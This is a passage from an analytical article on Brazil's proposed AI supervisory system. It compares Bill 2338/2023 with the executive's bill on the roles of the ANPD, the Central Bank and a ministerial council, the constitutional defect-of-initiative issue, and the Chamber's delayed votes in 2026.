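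| CRIA, one of the advisory bodies | A permanent council for regulatory cooperation | A committee of civil society, business and people affected by AI |

The bill is fairly clear about how the ANPD and the Central Bank would divide supervision of the lender. The ANPD would set the format and procedure for impact assessments and for reports of serious incidents. The Central Bank would receive the lender's incident records, order audits, impose penalties and decide how often the lender must update its assessment. The two could investigate together. The ANPD would also keep its powers under the LGPD, so the lender could still face both regulators over the same model.

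The recruitment software company would deal with the ANPD on everything, as under the Senate's text.

The bill also comes close to Palma's answer on residual competence. Article 5 contains the power to make general rules, and Article 6 contains the residual role. Under Article 8, sector regulators must observe the binding general rules when they write specific ones, but for their other tasks they need only take the ANPD's and the CBIA's general rules and guidance into account. A Central Bank that wanted more freedom would no doubt use that looser wording.

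The CBIA, made up mostly of ministers, would lead on strategy, which also answers part of Ribeiro's question about who is in charge. It would approve strategic guidelines for regulation and set the terms on which sector regulators coordinate. It could also require a regulator to consider updating the list of high-risk uses. This role fits the argument Rodrigo Ferreira of the Brazilian Mint made at the hearing of 17 June, that strategy should come before regulation and guide it (Ferreira, 2025, *Proteção dos direitos fundamentais e novas tecnologias*).

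The drawback is that the supervisor would be less independent of the government. With all five ministries on the council, the ANPD would hold one seat in six. The CBIA would have to consult the system's members before approving guidelines, but their advice would not bind it. In 2024 the ANPD warned that it could hardly regulate the public sector if ministries could give it orders, and the bill partly revives that problem. When a public body develops or uses a high-risk system, Article 5 lets the ANPD ask for explanations and issue recommendations and technical notes, which are fairly mild powers.

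A defender could reply that elected governments should set AI policy, and that the CBIA's listed powers don't include deciding individual cases or cancelling fines. That limit protects the lender's rejected applicants, but less so if the guidelines call for lenient regulation of credit models.

The bill goes further than the jurists' draft on sandboxes. Regulators could create simplified regimes and decide when to relax or waive obligations, following the CBIA's guidelines. Small firms, startups and research institutions would get priority access to sandboxes. But if the lender took its phone-bill project to the Central Bank, the ANPD would again receive only notice and a chance to comment.

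The executive's bill contains no list of high-risk uses or penalties, and it refers to enforcing obligations "in this Law" although nearly all the obligations on companies are in Bill 2338. If Congress passed only the executive's bill, Brazil would have a system of AI regulators with very little AI law to apply. To avoid this, Congress would have to merge the two texts or pass them together.

### Was the bill meant to cure a constitutional defect?

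Article 61 of Brazil's Constitution lets only the president introduce certain bills, including those that create bodies of the federal administration. If a member of Congress introduces such a bill, the resulting law has a *vício de iniciativa*, or defect of initiative, and the courts can strike it down. Bill 2338 runs this risk because a senator introduced it and it gives new duties to a federal agency and sets up new committees.

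CGI.br (2026), Brazil's internet steering committee, stated in a technical note approved on 23 January that the government had presented its bill to avoid this defect. In the memorandum attached to the bill, the ministers of management, communications and justice call it "necessary and opportune" for the executive to initiate a bill on how it should organise itself, but they describe Bill 2338 favourably and don't call any part of it unconstitutional.

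The government therefore very likely had a constitutional motive, though the ministers did not state it. It probably had other motives too. The president could have cured the defect by sending Congress the Senate's own version of the SIA, but the government instead put a council of ministers above the ANPD, which looks like a policy choice.

### The ANPD becomes an agency

By the time of the message, the ANPD had changed from an authority into a regulatory agency but kept its initials. Law 13.848 of 2019, Brazil's general law on these agencies, gives them roughly the independence that the ANPD had requested in May 2024. That independence includes the financial autonomy that Gomes had dropped from the Senate's definition of the competent authority.

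The new status makes it harder for a minister to pressure the ANPD over a particular case, but it doesn't by itself provide staff who can examine a credit model. The agency's workload was also growing because Law 15.211 of September 2025, which protects children online, had given it new duties. Speakers at the Chamber's hearings had already worried that AI would overburden the agency.

Data Privacy Brasil also asked whether the law on agencies should say more about the ANPD's role as a coordinator, as it does for competition, consumer protection and the environment. In the opinion, Palma proposed amending that law. Adding the coordinating role would be sensible, because independence from ministries gives the ANPD no influence over the Central Bank.

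### The missed dates of 2026

The *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) of the Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023 set 25 November 2025 as the deadline for Ribeiro's opinion, with debate and a committee vote by the end of the year. Instead, the executive sent its bill in December, with a different design for the system. The opinion and vote were rescheduled for 19 and 27 May 2026, but the Chamber missed both dates.

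On 7 June, Sobreira (2026) reported in *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda* that AI was back on the agenda for the second week of the month. Two days later, Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, ruled out a vote that week, and Ribeiro's report was still in preparation, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Motta also made progress conditional on talks with the Senate, Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*.

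Motta's condition makes sense because Bill 2338 started in the Senate, so any changes by the Chamber go back to the senators, who can reject them. Without a deal, the Chamber might spend months redesigning the SIA only for the Senate to restore its own version. But a deal has to cover the whole bill, including copyright, which was among the most heated subjects at the hearings, so agreement on the supervisor alone might not be enough to get a vote.

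On 1 October 2026 the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Congress was also considering Bill 846/2026, on AI governance in the public sector. The Chamber had apparently still not voted on Bill 2338 by early December.

### Supervision without an AI law

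Regulators can act in the meantime, without an AI statute, where AI involves something they already supervise. In July 2024, for example, the ANPD used the LGPD to order Meta to stop training its generative AI on Brazilians' personal data or face a daily fine of R$50,000. The agency lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to a compliance plan.

Sector regulators have their own tools, including the joint rules that Freire mentioned. Palma also says that federal agencies increasingly replace fines with agreements under which a company invests in something of public benefit. Palma's explanation is that Brazilian regulators detect few violations and collect very little of the fines they impose. The same weakness would affect the penalties in an AI law. The executive's bill would let regulators use such agreements in AI cases too.

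For now, the lender answers to the Central Bank for its lending and to the ANPD for its use of personal data. Rejected applicants keep their right to a review under the LGPD. But the lender has no general duty to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment or to keep the logs that the jurists wanted, so either regulator may find it hard to prove that the model discriminates. The recruitment software company answers to the ANPD on data protection and has no sector regulator. A company whose system uses no personal data and belongs to no regulated sector may have no specialised supervisor until Congress passes a law.
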